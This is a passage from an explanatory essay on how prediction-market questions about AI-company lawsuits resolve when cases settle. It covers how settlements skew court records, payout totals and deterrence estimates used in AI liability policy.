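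A forecasting question can resolve No even when the company agrees to pay. Manifold's *Will Anthropic be ordered to pay $1B+ in damages* required a court order for damages, so its creator announced that Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement would count as No. Metaculus' *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay* (2023) asked whether a company would have to pay $100 million or more before 2026 because of how it had used data to train a large model, and 60 forecasters put the probability at 10 percent. Metaculus ran the same question for a day on 30 October 2025, after a judge had given the Anthropic settlement preliminary approval, and 104 forecasters put the probability at 15.5 percent. By then, forecasters were probably guessing whether a court-approved settlement counted as an order to pay, and whether piracy counted as a use of training data, more than predicting the outcome of any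 lawsuit.

Manifold's *Which of the following lawsuits will prevail against OpenAI?* originally counted a voluntary dismissal as a loss for the plaintiff. When the plaintiffs in a privacy suit dropped it, the question's author scored it as No. The author later conceded that the suit had probably settled, and changed the rules so that settlements and voluntary dismissals cancel the question. Under the original rules, anyone using the site's past results to estimate how often plaintiffs beat OpenAI would have counted a suit that probably ended in a payment as a defeat.

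Secret settlement terms also cause problems for the rules of real-money markets. Accrue's *Will Elon Musk win his case against Sam Altman?*, a market with $915,000 in trades, would have counted a settlement as a win for Musk if the parties disclosed a net payment to him. If they sealed the terms and reporters could not establish who had paid, the settlement would have counted as No. A verdict may also leave the facts open. A jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, according to JBizNews, so he lost without a finding on whether Altman had done what Musk alleged.

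Few of these questions have enough forecasters to be reliable. On Manifold's *Which of these outcomes of the NYT vs. OpenAI lawsuit will occur?*, the chance of a settlement above $10 million was 53 percent and the chance of any settlement was 44 percent. The first can't be higher than the second, because every settlement above $10 million is also a settlement.

Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 December 2025, will the parties in Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) had clearer wording. It asked whether the two sides would announce a settlement of all the piracy claims before that date, and the judge's approval of the deal was expressly irrelevant. Only 11 people took part, compared with an average of 155 on the site's older questions. The final crowd forecast was 25 percent, and the question closed as Yes on 26 August, less than four weeks after it opened.

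Forecasting sites grade such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. Added up over both answers, it runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong answer. The crowd's 25 percent scores 0.75² + 0.75², or 1.125, while a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.5. One bad score doesn't prove that the crowd was foolish, because events with a 25 percent chance happen one time in four. But a judge had certified the class two weeks before the question opened, and forecasters who considered how that changes a defendant's position had good reason to go higher.

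Deadlines cause a separate problem. Metaculus had 33 forecasters on *Before March 1, 2026, will Meta settle the lawsuit*, about the states' case. The answer was No, and Meta settled five months later. The No meant only that Meta hadn't settled by the deadline, so it was a poor reason to think Meta expected to win. The most useful format lists settlement as a separate answer and sets a deadline years away, as Metaculus did with *What will be the outcome of Disney and Universal's copyright lawsuit* (2025) against the image generator Midjourney. That question closes at the end of 2028, and five forecasters put a settlement at 33 percent. Their forecast gives some indication of the odds of a deal, but the merits need a separate question.

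### Mistakes to avoid in policy

Legislators deciding whether AI needs new liability rules often start from what courts have done so far. Companies settled the most advanced chatbot cases before any jury heard them, so a lawmaker could be misled by the fact that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by late October 2026. That fact is weak evidence that the products are safe or that the claims are weak. Hylton and Kim (2023) warn researchers about the same problem in *Trial Selection and Estimating Damages Equations*. Published opinions come from the minority of disputes that did not settle, and if the strong claims settle, the ones left over are mostly weak. Appeals, which produce the most detailed opinions, come from cases that did not settle either before or after trial.

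Settlements can greatly skew which claims reach a ruling. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are sound, and companies settle 50 of the sound ones and 20 of the others. Courts decide the remaining 30, of which 10 are sound. If the courts get every case right, plaintiffs lose two-thirds of the decided cases, although most of the original claims were sound.

The opposite mistake is to add up the payouts and treat the total as a measure of harm. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it copied books, and part of Meta's $17 billion probably went toward ending a trial that was already under way. Companies also pay to avoid publicity, delay and legal bills, and the payouts leave out everyone who never sued. A state that wants to know how many teenagers chatbots have harmed needs health data or the companies' own records. Unlike a forecaster, it can demand those records.

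Judging whether lawsuits deter companies is harder still, because a company responds to its total expected cost and outsiders see only part of it. Tech Policy Press argues that large payouts give the public a sense of accountability while changing little. Its example is Facebook, whose share price rose after it paid the FTC $5 billion in 2019, about a tenth of its annual revenue. The example is fair, but the rise shows only that the penalty was smaller than investors had feared. The share price may have fallen months earlier, when investors first expected a fine.

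Public cases can also understate deterrence. Suppose a chatbot company earns an extra $80 million from a design that keeps teenagers talking late into the night, and the design costs it $40 million in public settlements and $60 million in secret ones. An analyst who counted only the public cases would conclude that the company comes out $40 million ahead and would recommend heavier penalties. The company actually loses $20 million, and its managers, who know the real total, already have reason to change the design. If the secret payments were only $10 million, the analyst would be right to want heavier penalties, but the public record would look the same. A regulator could tell the two situations apart if companies had to report every injury payment to it confidentially, as federal law requires for malpractice, and the reports would not need to name any family.
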